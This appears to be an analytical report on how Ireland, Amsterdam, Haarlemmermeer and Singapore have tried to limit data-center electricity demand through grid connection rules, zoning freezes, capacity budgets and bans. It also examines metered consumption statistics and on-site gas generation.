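EirGrid published its new procedure on 20 May 2026. It covers applications for the high-voltage network, while ESB Networks handles those of less than 20 MVA, according to EirGrid's *Demand connections*. EirGrid calls an area constrained if it would have to build new infrastructure there before the data center could connect. To test this, its engineers model the grid with the proposed site and the site's power plants added. The area fails if any equipment would exceed its rating by more than 1 MW, if an existing overload would grow by more than 1 MW, or if voltage, frequency or short-circuit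 currents would go outside the permitted range.

Storage that a developer installs to support a data center could overload local equipment. EirGrid gives the example of a 100 MW data center that relies on 300 MW of storage. While the storage recharges, the two together could draw 400 MW for a long time, which local equipment might not be able to carry.

EirGrid also tests how the data center would affect grid stability, and notes reports from other countries of AI data centers whose demand swings up and down. An application that fails any test does not proceed.

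EirGrid regards greater Dublin as fully constrained for large data centers, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules*. The end of the moratorium in December 2025 therefore made refusal more certain for large sites in the capital. The change mainly helped developers willing to build elsewhere, but their prospects are uncertain too. Large data centers outside Dublin would "very likely create a constrained region wherever they seek to connect", according to the official paper reported in The Irish Times.

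Data centers that are already connected keep their existing terms. If their owners ask for a higher MIC, Philip Lee notes, the new rules apply to the increase. The CRU's policy has made the old contracts more valuable, because an owner with unused capacity can fill it without building a power plant or buying renewable energy, while a new competitor must do both.

The CRU does not think connection rules are enough in the long run. It wants the state to plan where data centers go and how large the sector becomes. In January 2026 the government published a Large Energy User Action Plan, which proposes placing very large users near renewable energy, especially from 2030, including in "green energy parks". The plan is meant to encourage data centers, so it is unlikely to set a ceiling.

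### The challenge in court and in parliament

Three environmental groups, Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth, are challenging the December 2025 decision over fossil fuels and applied to the High Court for a judicial review in March 2026. According to Philip Lee, one issue is whether the 20% of electricity that need not be renewable is compatible with Ireland's climate act of 2015.

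That act requires the CRU to act consistently with the country's climate objectives, while the CRU regards security of supply as its primary role. The dispute therefore depends largely on how far the climate duty limits how the regulator protects supply. EirGrid's rules partly support the groups' factual claims. A plant that serves a data center must have no limit on its running hours, even one imposed by a permit, and it must remain available for as long as the connection lasts. A company that has paid for a gas plant on those terms will have a reason to run it. But the rules also allow storage in place of gas, and they require substantial renewable energy, while the 2021 direction required none.

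The case affects projects even before a judgment. EirGrid warns applicants that it may have to change its process if the groups win, and that they proceed in the meantime at their own risk. A bank asked to finance a power plant, a data center and several wind farms together would want to know the outcome first.

In parliament, the critics wanted to return to a complete stop. On 17 June 2026 Ciarán Ahern, the Labour Party's climate spokesperson, called in the Dáil, the lower house, for a levy on data centers and a moratorium on building new ones. The energy minister, Darragh O'Brien, rejected Labour's motion and put forward a counter-motion. Matthews (2026) reports the debate in *Energy minister says data centres are good for Ireland*.

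Ahern argued mainly that data centers raise household bills. He said their demand keeps gas plants setting the wholesale price of electricity, which raises the price for everyone, and that they use 22% of the country's electricity and could reach 30% by 2030. O'Brien replied that data centers are good for a small open economy, compared them to the car industry in Germany, and said that insulating homes was a better way to protect families.

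O'Brien and Ahern were partly answering different questions. O'Brien's comparison concerns what data centers bring to the economy, not who should pay for the power they use. Ahern's price argument is plausible, since extra demand brings more expensive plants into use, but it supports the levy better than the moratorium. A levy could raise money from the data centers that push up prices today. A moratorium on new ones would not affect existing data centers or their unused contracts, and around Dublin it would forbid large projects that EirGrid already refuses.

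## What did Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer stop, and why did the limits return?

On 11 July 2019 the councils of Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, stopped new data centers for a year. Both used a *voorbereidingsbesluit*, or preparatory decision, in which a Dutch council declares that it is writing a new zoning plan and freezes development in the meantime. Under Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019), officials had to put building permit applications on hold, and owners could not change the use of their land or buildings. The freeze covered the whole municipality, and companies could not object or appeal.

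The councils needed a freeze because their zoning plans gave them almost no grounds for refusing a data center. Dutch plans classify businesses by their effect on the surroundings, and data centers are classed as low-impact. According to *Increasing control of data centre locations*, a briefing by the law firm Stibbe, they are therefore allowed in ordinary business parks, where a municipality cannot refuse a permit if the project also meets the building rules.

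Haarlemmermeer had 23 data centers in operation or under construction, and the industry used about 18% of the municipality's electricity, according to Gemeente Haarlemmermeer (2020). Parts of the local grid were already short of capacity. Companies had asked for another 697 MVA from TenneT, which runs the national high-voltage grid, and Liander, which runs the regional network. Only 195 MVA of that was for firm plans.

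The freeze applied to land use and left grid connection agreements in force. It also exempted some projects already under way. CyrusOne, a data-center company, could go ahead with a second building of about 30 MVA in Haarlemmermeer because the municipality had known of the application before the freeze and the project already had an environmental permit.

### Two power budgets

Each municipality then wrote a policy that limited how much connection capacity new and expanded data centers could add by 2030. Haarlemmermeer allowed 750 MVA across four business parks, with 350 MVA at Schiphol-Rijk, 200 MVA at Schiphol Trade Park, and 100 MVA each at Polanenpark and Corneliahoeve. It aimed for at most 70 MVA a year. It wanted no hyperscale sites, which don't need the dense network links around Amsterdam's internet exchange, and it promised no further room after 2030.

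Haarlemmermeer's policy total is 750 MVA, of which the council made 550 MVA legally binding in October 2020. According to the municipal documents, the council used an umbrella zoning plan, which adds the same rules to many existing zoning plans at once, and left out Schiphol Trade Park's 200 MVA because that site still needed a zoning plan of its own. Several accounts, including Stibbe's and DLA Piper's *Data centers in the Netherlands* (2022), give the binding 550 MVA as the total.

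Amsterdam's council adopted its policy on 17 December 2020. It chose the lowest growth option it considered, which allowed 670 MVA of growth by 2030 (67 MVA a year) in four existing clusters: Science Park, Amstel III in the southeast, the port, and the Schinkelkwartier in the south. New centers had to have a design PUE below 1.2, use several floors to save land, and install equipment to supply their waste heat to a heating network.

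Amsterdam, however, did not adopt an umbrella plan. Its freeze had expired on 31 July 2020, and the old zoning plans had allowed data centers again since then. Stibbe points out that the city could enforce its policy only by writing terms into the lease if it owned the land, or by refusing an exception if a project conflicted with the zoning plan. It could do neither when a developer had a private plot where the zoning plan already allowed data centers. Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres* reports that the council also gave up its plan to impose the environmental requirements by law, and that officials would negotiate them with the industry instead.

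### How much the budgets held back

The Amsterdam metropolitan region hired two consultancies, BCI and CE Delft, to produce the official forecast. They expected data centers in the region to need between 2,000 and 3,000 MVA of additional capacity by 2030 and advised planning for at least 2,500 MVA. The two budgets add up to 1,420 MVA, or 57% of the recommended minimum.

The cut was less severe than it looks because the municipalities did not intend to house all the demand. The consultants thought that about 60% of it, or 1,500 MVA, came from data centers that had to be close to the internet exchange. The rest could go elsewhere in the country. The budgets fell only about 5% short of the demand that had to be local.

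The forecast from the Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade body, was lower still, with Haarlemmermeer adding 50 to 60 MVA a year, and at most 600 MVA by 2030. The association thought the official figure did not account for speculative requests, the problems on the grid, or the years it takes a site to use the power it has contracted. On its forecast, Haarlemmermeer's 750 MVA was more than enough. The association expected growth of 10% a year, but Liander thought 18% was realistic once new substations had relieved the shortage.

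The Dutch Data Center Association welcomed the limits. In its *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area* (2020), its director, Stijn Grove, said he was "positive about the growth path in both proposals". He later told Computer Weekly that there would in effect be no restraint on the industry's growth. The magazine estimated that the limits left room for an industry almost three times its existing size.

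Grove had an interest in reassuring investors, but later figures from Liander support him, at least for Amsterdam. According to the city's revised policy (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026), the contracted capacity of data centers in the city rose from about 60 MW in 2010 to 150 MW in 2024, an average of roughly 6 MW a year. The budget allowed 67 MVA a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a site's connection can often carry more than its owner has contracted for, and Liander's figures may leave out sites connected directly to TenneT's grid. Even so, a limit about ten times the earlier rate of growth would not have restrained much.

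The limit was tighter for newcomers because expansions already agreed with two large operators, Equinix and Global Switch, would take up nearly all of Amsterdam's room until 2025, Computer Weekly reported. The city would not cooperate with any new project due for completion before then.

The grid was a tighter limit than either budget, because data centers could not use most of the 750 MVA without a larger network. The network companies had told the consultants that nearly every substation in the region was fully committed and that they could not meet the demand for another six to eight years. The rules also barred them from building extra capacity until they were reasonably sure that customers would use it. In Haarlemmermeer, further growth at Corneliahoeve had to wait for a new substation. Schiphol-Rijk needed either that station or one paid for by the data centers, and Schiphol Trade Park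 was a long-term prospect.

### The province and the state add their own limits

Amsterdam's council asked for a stricter policy in mid-2021, months after adopting the first. While the city was working on it, the province and the national government stepped in.

The province of North Holland, which includes both municipalities, adopted its data-center strategy in January 2022. The strategy restricts new centers with more than 2,000 square meters of floor space and at least 5 MVA of connection capacity to business parks in Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer and Hollands Kroon, a rural municipality in the north of the province. The province turned this into an instruction that municipalities must follow when they change a zoning plan or grant an exception to one. The instruction does not affect building rights under existing plans, so it could not close the gap in Amsterdam's policy.

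The national government was concerned about hyperscale sites. In 2021 the Netherlands had two, at Middenmeer in Hollands Kroon and at Eemshaven on the northeastern coast, and Stibbe mentions talk of a third near Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. Meta's plan to build there set off a national dispute over how much farmland and renewable power one foreign company should get, and Meta abandoned it in 2022.

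On 16 February 2022, during that dispute, the government took its own preparatory decision, which required local officials to hold any building application for a hyperscale center for nine months. According to DLA Piper, the decision defined a hyperscale center as a site of more than 10 hectares with at least 70 MW of electrical power. It covered the whole country except Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland, the municipality that includes Eemshaven. A permanent rule followed on 1 January 2024. It bans new hyperscale centers except at a few locations in the same two municipalities, according to *Challenges in the Dutch Data Center Market*, a briefing by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig. Centers that already existed or had permission can stay.

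The national rule applies only to sites that exceed both 70 MW and 10 hectares, which leaves out many large data centers. Haarlemmermeer's policy allows 100 MVA on 7.9 hectares at Polanenpark, which is well over the power threshold but under the land threshold. Developers can also fit more power on the same land by adding floors, which Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer both require where they can. The rule is better at protecting farmland from very large, low buildings than at limiting electricity use.

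| Rule | Data centers covered | Where new ones may open |
|---|---|---|
| North Holland strategy, 2022 | More than 2,000 m² of floor space and at least 5 MVA | Business parks in Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer and Hollands Kroon |
| National rule, 2024 | More than 10 hectares and 70 MW | A few locations in Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon |
| Amsterdam zoning plan, 2025 | More than 2,000 m² of floor space and more than 5 MVA | Nowhere, apart from projects that the city already had under consideration |

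### Amsterdam changes its budget into a ban

Amsterdam returned to the subject for two reasons, one of them legal. According to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vestigingsbeleid datacenters Amsterdam 2020-2030, eerste herziening* (2023), the draft of the revised policy, the city had more than 450 zoning plans and could not rule out that some of them still allowed data centers. While those rights existed, the city could not guarantee that any ceiling would hold.

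The other reason was the amount of grid infrastructure the growth would require. A June 2024 study concluded that restricting data centers could save the city from building three substations. That would free about 21,000 square meters of land, underground space for cables, and scarce connection points on TenneT's grid. A 40 MVA data center needs five separate cable circuits under the streets. The city preferred to keep the space for other purposes, such as housing.

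The benefits of hosting the centers were harder for the municipalities to see. BCI and CE Delft had found few direct gains for the region, about 2,400 jobs and 5% of the tech sector's output, and thought the main benefit, a more digital economy, was spread across the country. Another consultancy, Stratix, credited the industry with 5,000 to 7,000 jobs in Haarlemmermeer alone. Both municipalities nevertheless came to see data centers as a national interest whose burdens fell locally. In its policy, Haarlemmermeer called on the state to help develop a new cluster at Almere, and Amsterdam later questioned whether the city or the state should have the central role.

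In November 2023 Amsterdam's council took a second preparatory decision, again for one year. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Kennisgeving Voorbereidingsbesluit datacenters* (2023), existing projects could still go ahead up to a total of 350 MVA, about half of the original budget. Anything beyond that had to demonstrably serve the city's interests, such as by moving a data center out of the way of new housing. On 28 December the city opened a draft umbrella plan for comment. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Kennisgeving ontwerp paraplubestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam* (2023) describes the change as a move from 670 MVA of room to a policy of "no, unless". The city published the draft four days before a new planning law took effect so that it could finish the plan under the old law, which had settled case law.

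Four parties objected: Global Switch, Equinix, the trade association, and the smaller operator Switch Datacenters. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Nota van beantwoording zienswijzen bestemmingsplan Datacenters* (2025) summarizes and answers their arguments, which are directly relevant to whether a government can ration power through planning law.

Global Switch argued that a site's connection capacity is a matter between the data center and its network company. It said the city has no authority over that capacity and cannot see how much existing sites have, so the city should regulate only spatial things such as floor area. The city replied that it was limiting the growth of data centers, not regulating connections. It used megavolt-amperes, as the province and the state do, only to define which centers the plan covered. It said its reasons were spatial, because large centers bring substations and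 cables that take up land.

Another objection was that Amsterdam could not reserve all 350 MVA for the companies already in the queue. Equinix and Global Switch argued that a ceiling on capacity creates a scarce right, as a limit on the number of permits does. The Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, had ruled in a 2016 case about a gaming arcade that an authority which limits permits must give all interested parties an equal chance of getting one.

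The city answered that a zoning plan may create scarcity for spatial reasons without counting as a distribution of scarce permits, and cited a 2018 opinion to the Council of State in a wind farm case. It had also rewritten the plan so that the final version mentions no total. The final plan prohibits new data centers above the size threshold and gives officials no power to make exceptions, so the city argued that it needs no procedure for sharing out capacity. Companies already in the queue can still ask for an exception under the general planning law.

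If the city is right, Dutch law makes a ban on new capacity easier to defend than a budget.

A ban treats all newcomers alike, so Amsterdam does not have to choose among companies as it would under a budget. Singapore handles the same problem by holding open competitions for its capacity. But Amsterdam's ban still has exceptions that only some companies can apply for, and a competitor could argue that the city is in effect still handing out a scarce right.

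The trade association asked for a "predictable and workable" growth ceiling instead of a ban, and complained that its members had made investment plans based on the 2020 policy. The city replied that companies must have known about the grid shortage and had proposed only projects it already knew about. It doubted that the market would have used the rest of the budget.

That is weak evidence of low demand, because the 2020 policy turned away new projects due before 2025, and developers who expected no grid connection had little reason to apply. But it suggests that cutting the budget from 670 to 350 MVA cancelled few projects that anyone was ready to build.

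Amsterdam's executive approved the final version of the data-center zoning plan in April 2025. The council voted for it on 12 June, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van het bestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam* (2025). NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025) reports that four applications from before the deadline of 28 December 2023 remained under the old rules, and that in 2030 the city would look again at options for more data centers. The deadline does not apply in Weesp, a town that merged with Amsterdam in 2022, where Equinix has been considering an expansion since about 2019.

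The ban therefore leaves room for a good deal of growth. The city expected the surviving projects to total 350 MVA, though it said the figure might be lower. Global Switch alone has a site planned for up to 72 MVA, which it is building in phases under a 2013 master plan. Existing centers can also use more of their contracted power, since their combined peak demand in 2024 was about 100 MW of the 150 MW contracted. Because the plan covers only sites that exceed both thresholds, a building with less than 2,000 square meters of floor space would be exempt whatever its power demand.

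Unlike the two preparatory decisions, the plan could be challenged in court. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Gewijzigde vaststelling paraplubestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam* (2025) gave opponents until 31 July 2025 to appeal to the Council of State. An appeal alone would not suspend the plan, so opponents who wanted to delay it also had to ask the court for an interim order before that date.

### A full grid

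On 18 October 2023, three weeks before the council's second freeze, TenneT announced that the high-voltage grid in North Holland was full. At the end of 2024 it declared "code red". Until about 2032, large users in the province cannot, in principle, get a new connection or expand an existing one. This also applies in Haarlemmermeer, regardless of how much of its 750 MVA remains.

A developer who proposed a new data center in Amsterdam in 2024 therefore faced both the ban and a shortage of grid capacity. Either would have been enough to stop the project, so it is hard to credit the ban with preventing much new data-center capacity before about 2032. The four surviving applications face the same shortage, unless the companies behind them already hold the grid capacity they need.

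The ban matters more for the years after the shortage, because Liander and TenneT are now designing the network that will end it. If they expect fewer data centers, they can leave out the three substations, and a later council that wanted the industry back would have to find land for them and wait for construction. The city told the trade association that it could reconsider growth once the network companies had reinforced the grid. Its 2030 review is due about two years before TenneT expects to have room.

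Amsterdam cannot decide who gets the power in the meantime. It wants the network companies to reserve capacity for housing, new neighborhoods and public services, but the national regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), sets the rules. According to the city's revised policy, the ACM's framework for moving projects to the top of the waiting list gives priority to crucial safety services, housing, education and health care. Data centers are not included, so a commercial one would have to wait behind those projects even if the city had no ban.

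The framework does not create capacity, so a school at the top of the list still has to wait until the network company has power available.

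## Did data-center electricity use stop growing?

Data centers in Ireland used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, the year of the CRU's direction. The Central Statistics Office reports that their metered consumption rose from 4,012 GWh to 7,663 GWh, or from an average draw of about 458 MW to about 875 MW. Ireland has the best evidence of the three places because its statistics cover the same area as its moratorium and run from well before it began until it ended.

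| Year | Data centers (GWh) | Added since the year before (GWh) | Growth | Average draw (MW) | Growth, all other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,490 | 308 | 14% | 284 | −2% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 540 | 22% | 345 | 0% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 | 32% | 458 | 2% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 | 31% | 602 | 0% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 | 20% | 724 | −1% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 | 10% | 794 | 3% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 | 10% | 875 | 2% |

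Data centers accounted for 81% of the increase in Ireland's metered electricity use between 2021 and 2025, and their share of the total rose from 14% to 23%. All other customers together used 3.4% more in 2025 than in 2021, though households used about 2.5% less, according to the breakdown in the CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption 2025* (2026).

The CRU issued its direction in late November 2021. Data centers drew an average of 484 MW in the last quarter of that year and 902 MW in the last quarter of 2025, an increase of 86%. Year-on-year growth rose from 25% in the quarter when the CRU acted to 36% in the last quarter of 2022. It then fell to 14% by the end of 2023 and has stayed between about 9% and 12% in every quarter since.

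Consumption might have grown faster without the moratorium, but any estimate of the effect depends heavily on the trend chosen for comparison, and the figures don't show which trend is right. From 2015 to 2020, consumption grew by an average of 19.6% a year. If that rate had continued after 2021, consumption would have reached about 8,200 GWh in 2025, only 540 GWh more than the metered total, which would mean the moratorium cut it by at most 7%. If consumption had kept growing at the 2021 rate of 32%, it would have reached about 12,300 GWh, which would mean a cut of up to 38%.

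### Contracts signed before the moratorium

The direction stopped new contracts, but sites with signed contracts kept drawing more power. The agreements EirGrid had made by mid-2021, which the restrictions did not affect, covered about 1,800 MW, roughly four times data centers' average draw that year.

The *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026–2035* is a forecast by EirGrid and SONI, the grid operators of Ireland and Northern Ireland. It reports that at the end of June 2025, data centers and other large technology customers held contracts for about 2,100 MVA on EirGrid's network and another 300 MVA on the local network in Dublin. Only one data center had obtained a contract under the 2021 criteria. Nearly all of the 3,651 GWh increase in data-center electricity use between 2021 and 2025 therefore came from sites with older contracts.

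Data centers still have plenty of room to grow under their existing contracts. The 875 MW they drew in 2025 is a little over a third of the 2,400 MVA under contract. The comparison is rough because the contracted total includes some technology customers that are not data centers and omits smaller data centers on ordinary business connections. EirGrid counts those smaller sites with other commercial customers, while the CSO counts them as data centers.

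If the CRU had instead capped data centers' power draw at the 2021 level, they would have used 10.2 TWh less electricity over the next four years, which is more than all Irish households used in 2025.

Growth can also continue for years without new contracts. The CRU cites a forecast that consumption under contracts already signed would reach 14.6 TWh in 2034, almost double the metered consumption in 2025. Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain* says data centers would use 31% of Ireland's electricity by then. When the moratorium began, EirGrid forecast a share of 23% to 30% by the end of the decade. On the CSO's measure, data centers reached the bottom of that range in 2025.

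The CRU's forecast has a weak starting point because it assumed 9.4 TWh for 2025, about 23% more than the CSO's metered total. Part of the gap may come from technology customers that EirGrid includes and the CSO doesn't, and part from sites filling more slowly than EirGrid expected. The forecast for 2034 is still plausible. Data centers would have to add about 770 GWh a year to reach it from the CSO's total, and they added 690 GWh in 2025.

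### Why growth slowed after 2022

The fall from 31% to 10% is partly due to data centers' much larger total electricity use, since their use grew by more in 2025 than in any year before 2021. But the larger total doesn't explain the whole fall, because the annual increase itself roughly halved between 2022 and 2024.

The slowdown could be a delayed effect of the moratorium. Sites that signed before 2021 would fill up one by one, with no new sites to replace them. The timing fits if a data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, since projects refused in early 2022 would have opened between mid-2023 and early 2025. It fits less well if the grid work takes five to ten years, as Song and colleagues found, because most of the refused projects would not have had power by 2025 even if they had been approved.

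The unused contracts also count against this explanation, though not decisively. A company whose site is full cannot use the spare capacity in a competitor's contract, so the moratorium could have held back some companies while others had more capacity than they needed. The published totals do not show how the spare capacity is divided among owners.

Demand for Irish data centers does not appear to have reached its natural limit, because companies still want to build many more. In late 2025 the network companies reported potential demand for about 5.8 GW beyond existing contracts, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025). That is more than six times data centers' average draw that year. Many of these projects will never be built, but if only a tenth of the potential demand materialized, it would add 580 MW, two-thirds of the 2025 average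 draw.

There is a little evidence of weaker demand from data centers. EirGrid and SONI slightly lowered their forecast of total demand up to 2030, mainly because of "delayed growth" in new technology loads and fewer electric vehicles and heat pumps. However, they define new technology loads as large technology customers other than data centers, so this evidence is at best indirect.

Greater efficiency is harder to test because meters record electricity use, not computing. If computing in Ireland had kept growing at 20% a year while electricity use grew at 10%, each unit of computing would have needed about 8% less electricity every year. Better cooling could provide only three years of such gains, even if it lowered a site's PUE from 1.3 to the ideal of 1.0. More efficient chips could provide them for longer, but chips were also improving in 2021 and 2022, when electricity use rose by more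 than 30% a year. Efficiency explains the slowdown only if it began improving much faster around 2023.

Growth in 2021 and 2022 may also have been unusual. A small number of data centers use most of the electricity, so two or three large sites opening together could cause a surge that ended once they filled. But growth in 2024 and 2025 was also below the 14% to 24% recorded in the years before the surge.

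Saturation is the least convincing of these explanations. The moratorium probably contributed to the slowdown, but the spare capacity under contract suggests that its main effect on consumption is still to come. Comparing each site's meter readings with its contracted capacity would resolve much of the uncertainty, but the CSO publishes only national totals.

### How the CSO finds data centers

The CSO's totals depend on its judgment about which meters to count. ESB Networks supplies the readings but does not identify which ones belong to data centers, and there is no agreed definition of a data center. CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025* explains how statisticians search about 2.6 million meters. They look up the names and aliases of known operators, check customers in certain business parks, and examine every meter that records more than 1 GWh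 a year. They also look for sites that use a lot of electricity but have few employees and no other activity, such as cement making, that would explain it.

For the first two searches, the threshold is half a gigawatt-hour a year, an average draw of only 57 kilowatts, so the method should miss very few commercial data centers. It counts only meters that mainly serve a data center, so it leaves out server rooms inside offices. If a new site falls below the thresholds at first, the CSO adds it later and revises earlier years. Recent revisions have been tiny. The latest release raised the 2024 figure from 6,969 to 6,973 GWh.

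A second set of figures, which does not depend on identifying data centers, supports the result. ESB Networks puts its biggest customers in a few tariff groups, which the CSO combines as "Large Energy Users". Their consumption rose by 4,266 GWh, from 6,546 GWh in 2021 to 10,812 GWh in 2025. This is enough to include the 3,651 GWh of growth that the CSO attributes to data centers.

The meters record only electricity taken from the grid, so the series leaves out power that a company generates and uses on its own site. The 110 MW off-grid system in Dublin opened in March 2026 and did not affect the 2025 total. If it ran at full output all year, it would supply about 960 GWh, equal to 13% of what the CSO counted in 2025. Future figures could therefore show a slowdown that partly reflects companies leaving the grid.

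### Singapore has too little data

The communications ministry's figures for Singapore cover only 2019 and 2020. They show that data-center electricity use rose 24% in 2020, the first full year of the pause, compared with 22% in Ireland, which had no moratorium at the time. The pandemic affected both countries.

For later years, capacity figures are a poor substitute for consumption data. Singapore's official totals would leave consumption uncertain even if they were clearly defined. The Dutch statistics office, CBS, prefers metered supply because nobody outside the companies knows the exact capacity, efficiency and utilization of most data centers (*Electricity supplied to data centres, 2017-2019*).

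IMDA counted 1,400 MW of data-center capacity in 2024, which would use 12.3 TWh a year at full power. At 30% of full power it would use about 3.7 TWh, slightly more than the 3.4 TWh used in 2020, and at 60% about 7.4 TWh, more than double. Consumption has probably risen, but the published figures do not show by how much.

### The Netherlands has a national series

CBS has a yearly series like the Irish one, but it covers the whole country. CBS's *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity* gives a total of about 2,750 GWh in 2019, the year of the first freeze in Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer, and a provisional 5,100 GWh in 2024. Use rose 85%, from an average draw of about 310 MW to 580 MW. The series covers only connections where the data center is the main activity, so it leaves out university and hospital computer rooms.

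Data centers' electricity use rose 37% in the Netherlands and 74% in Ireland between 2021 and 2024. It grew faster in Ireland even though Ireland had stopped nearly all new contracts, while the Dutch limits covered only certain places and sizes of site. The most likely reason is that Irish companies already held a large amount of unused contracted capacity.

As in Ireland, Dutch growth came largely from existing sites. About 45 data centers that each use at least 10 GWh a year account for around 90% of the sector's electricity use. According to CBS, their number has stayed roughly the same in the last few years, but they used 39% more electricity in 2024 than in 2021. Growth was uneven, at 15% in 2022, 4% in 2023 and 13% in 2024. With so few large sites, one or two slow years in either country may not signal a lasting slowdown.

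The national figures are a poor measure of data-center electricity use in Amsterdam because a large share of the consumption is elsewhere. Microsoft's data center at Middenmeer, about 50 km north of the city, used 1.17 TWh in 2025, according to DutchReview's *1% of the Netherlands’ electricity is used up by Microsoft’s data centre* (2026). That is nearly a quarter of what all Dutch data centers used in 2024.

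CBS's first study did separate Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer from the rest of the country. Between 2017 and 2019, the electricity supplied to data centers grew by 65% in the two municipalities together and by 68% elsewhere. These similar growth rates before the freeze are a good starting point for a natural experiment. If CBS published the same split for later years, an analyst could check whether the two municipalities then fell behind. Even a clear gap would need careful interpretation, since the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that a full grid and limits on nitrogen pollution are holding data centers back, as well as stricter siting policy.

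Network companies have more detailed figures showing each customer's use, but the government treats them as confidential, according to another answer in the record of the Tweede Kamer. Swertz (2026), who heads energy statistics at CBS, attributes the low response to a 2024 reporting scheme for data centers to two causes: companies did not have to reply, and the results would be published company by company. The data now go only to the European Commission. Neither the Irish nor the Dutch series separates AI from other computing, but CBS planned to work on AI's electricity use in autumn 2026.

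Haarlemmermeer publishes a register of the capacity it has allowed under its 2020 policy. By the end of 2024, the municipality had granted permits to five projects totaling 277.5 MVA, according to Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Beschikbare ontwikkelruimte voor datacenters* (2024). This averages about 66 MVA a year since the council adopted the policy, close to its aim of at most 70 MVA a year. Six more applications, totaling 349.8 MVA, were pending, and a seventh was listed without a figure.

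All six are at Schiphol-Rijk, where the municipality had already granted 72.5 MVA. Together they would bring that business park to about 422 MVA, over its allowance of 350 MVA. The municipality therefore has to refuse or shrink some of them, or exceed its own limit. However, the register counts permits, not power in use.

### Three kinds of ceiling

Only a cap on the power that data centers draw would have directly stopped their electricity use from growing. None of the governments set one for the whole industry.

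| Ceiling on | Singapore | Ireland | Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contracts or allocations | Set: no new state land for data centers from 2019, then about 280 MW awarded through competitions. Apparently met, though some older projects continued. | Set in effect from November 2021. Almost fully met, with one new contract by June 2025. | Not set by the municipalities. A full grid has blocked new connections separately. |
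| Built capacity | Not set. The government plans to add more. | Not set. Owners may build up to the capacity in their contracts. | Set as a limit on additions. Haarlemmermeer had granted 277.5 of its 750 MVA by the end of 2024. Amsterdam replaced its budget of 670 MVA with a ban on large new sites in 2025. |
| Power drawn | Not set. No consumption figures after 2020 to judge by. | Not set, apart from each site's contracted maximum. Consumption rose 91% from 2021 to 2025. | Not set, apart from each site's contracted maximum. National consumption rose 85% from 2019 to 2024, with no local figures for those years. |

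## Could developers get round a limit by making their own power?

A data center that is not connected to the grid can avoid a limit that a government imposes through the grid, as long as it has fuel and a site for its generators.

Irish developers were looking into making their own power before the November 2021 restrictions. Data centers' requests for gas connections rose each year from 2019 to 2021 because operators could not connect to the electricity grid, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centre demands for gas connections 'could damage Ireland's emissions targets'*. EirGrid's 2019 policy, which offered firm supply to companies that built their own plants, probably prompted some of the requests too. After the restrictions, the data centers seeking gas connections could have used three times as much power as all existing facilities in Ireland, according to Business Post's *Cabinet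 row sparked by surge in data centre gas requests*.

### What an on-site plant needs

Most on-site plants burn gas in engines or turbines that drive generators. A battery covers sudden changes in the computers' demand while the generators adjust. Such a system is a microgrid, a small network that generates its own power and can run apart from the public grid.

The developer needs a gas contract, planning permission for the plant and a license for its emissions. Irish plants that burn fuel at a rate of 50 MW or more need an industrial emissions license from the Environmental Protection Agency. Those above 20 MW also need carbon allowances under the EU's emissions trading system. Both thresholds are measured in thermal megawatts, the rate at which the fuel supplies energy. A gas engine that burns 100 thermal megawatts of fuel generates roughly 45 MW of electricity.

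If gas costs €30 per megawatt-hour, the fuel for one megawatt-hour of electricity costs about €67. Burning it releases about 0.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which adds €31 at a carbon price of €70 a tonne. Fuel and carbon together cost nearly €100, before engines or maintenance. Each €10 rise in the gas price adds about €22 to the cost of a megawatt-hour of electricity.

Grid customers share the cost of spare power stations, while a site without a grid connection has to buy all its own spares. Suppose a site needs 60 MW and runs 10 MW engines that are each out of service 5% of the time, independently of one another. With six engines, the site would be short of power about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). With eight, it would be short for about 51 hours a year, and with ten, or 100 MW of capacity, for about half an hour a year. Even then, a failure of the gas supply would stop all ten engines at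 once unless the site stored another fuel.

The main attraction of generating their own power is speed. A company that already held a gas contract could avoid waiting years for a grid connection, but the queue for new gas contracts soon stopped as well.

### Ireland stops the queue for gas

In July 2022 the Irish government said that islanded data centers, which are not connected to the electricity grid, would not be in line with national policy if they ran mainly on fossil fuels. According to RTÉ, it argued that they would raise emissions and could shift the supply risk from electricity to gas, much of which Ireland imports. The climate minister, Eamon Ryan, then wrote about the new policy to the chief executive of Gas Networks Ireland (GNI), the state-owned company that runs the gas network.

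Ryan could not order GNI to refuse data centers. In October 2022 he told parliament that gas connections were an operational matter for the company, in which he had no statutory function, according to the Oireachtas record. GNI also cannot lawfully refuse a large customer on the grounds that the network might run short in future, as Philip Lee's *CRU Proposed Direction on Interruptible Gas Connections* (2026) explains.

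GNI instead stopped signing contracts with data centers until the CRU had reviewed its connection policy. By June 2025, 15 data centers had been waiting for up to three years, according to The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025). Business Post's *Lift block on data centres, Gas Networks Ireland urges* reports that GNI challenged the government's restriction on large users.

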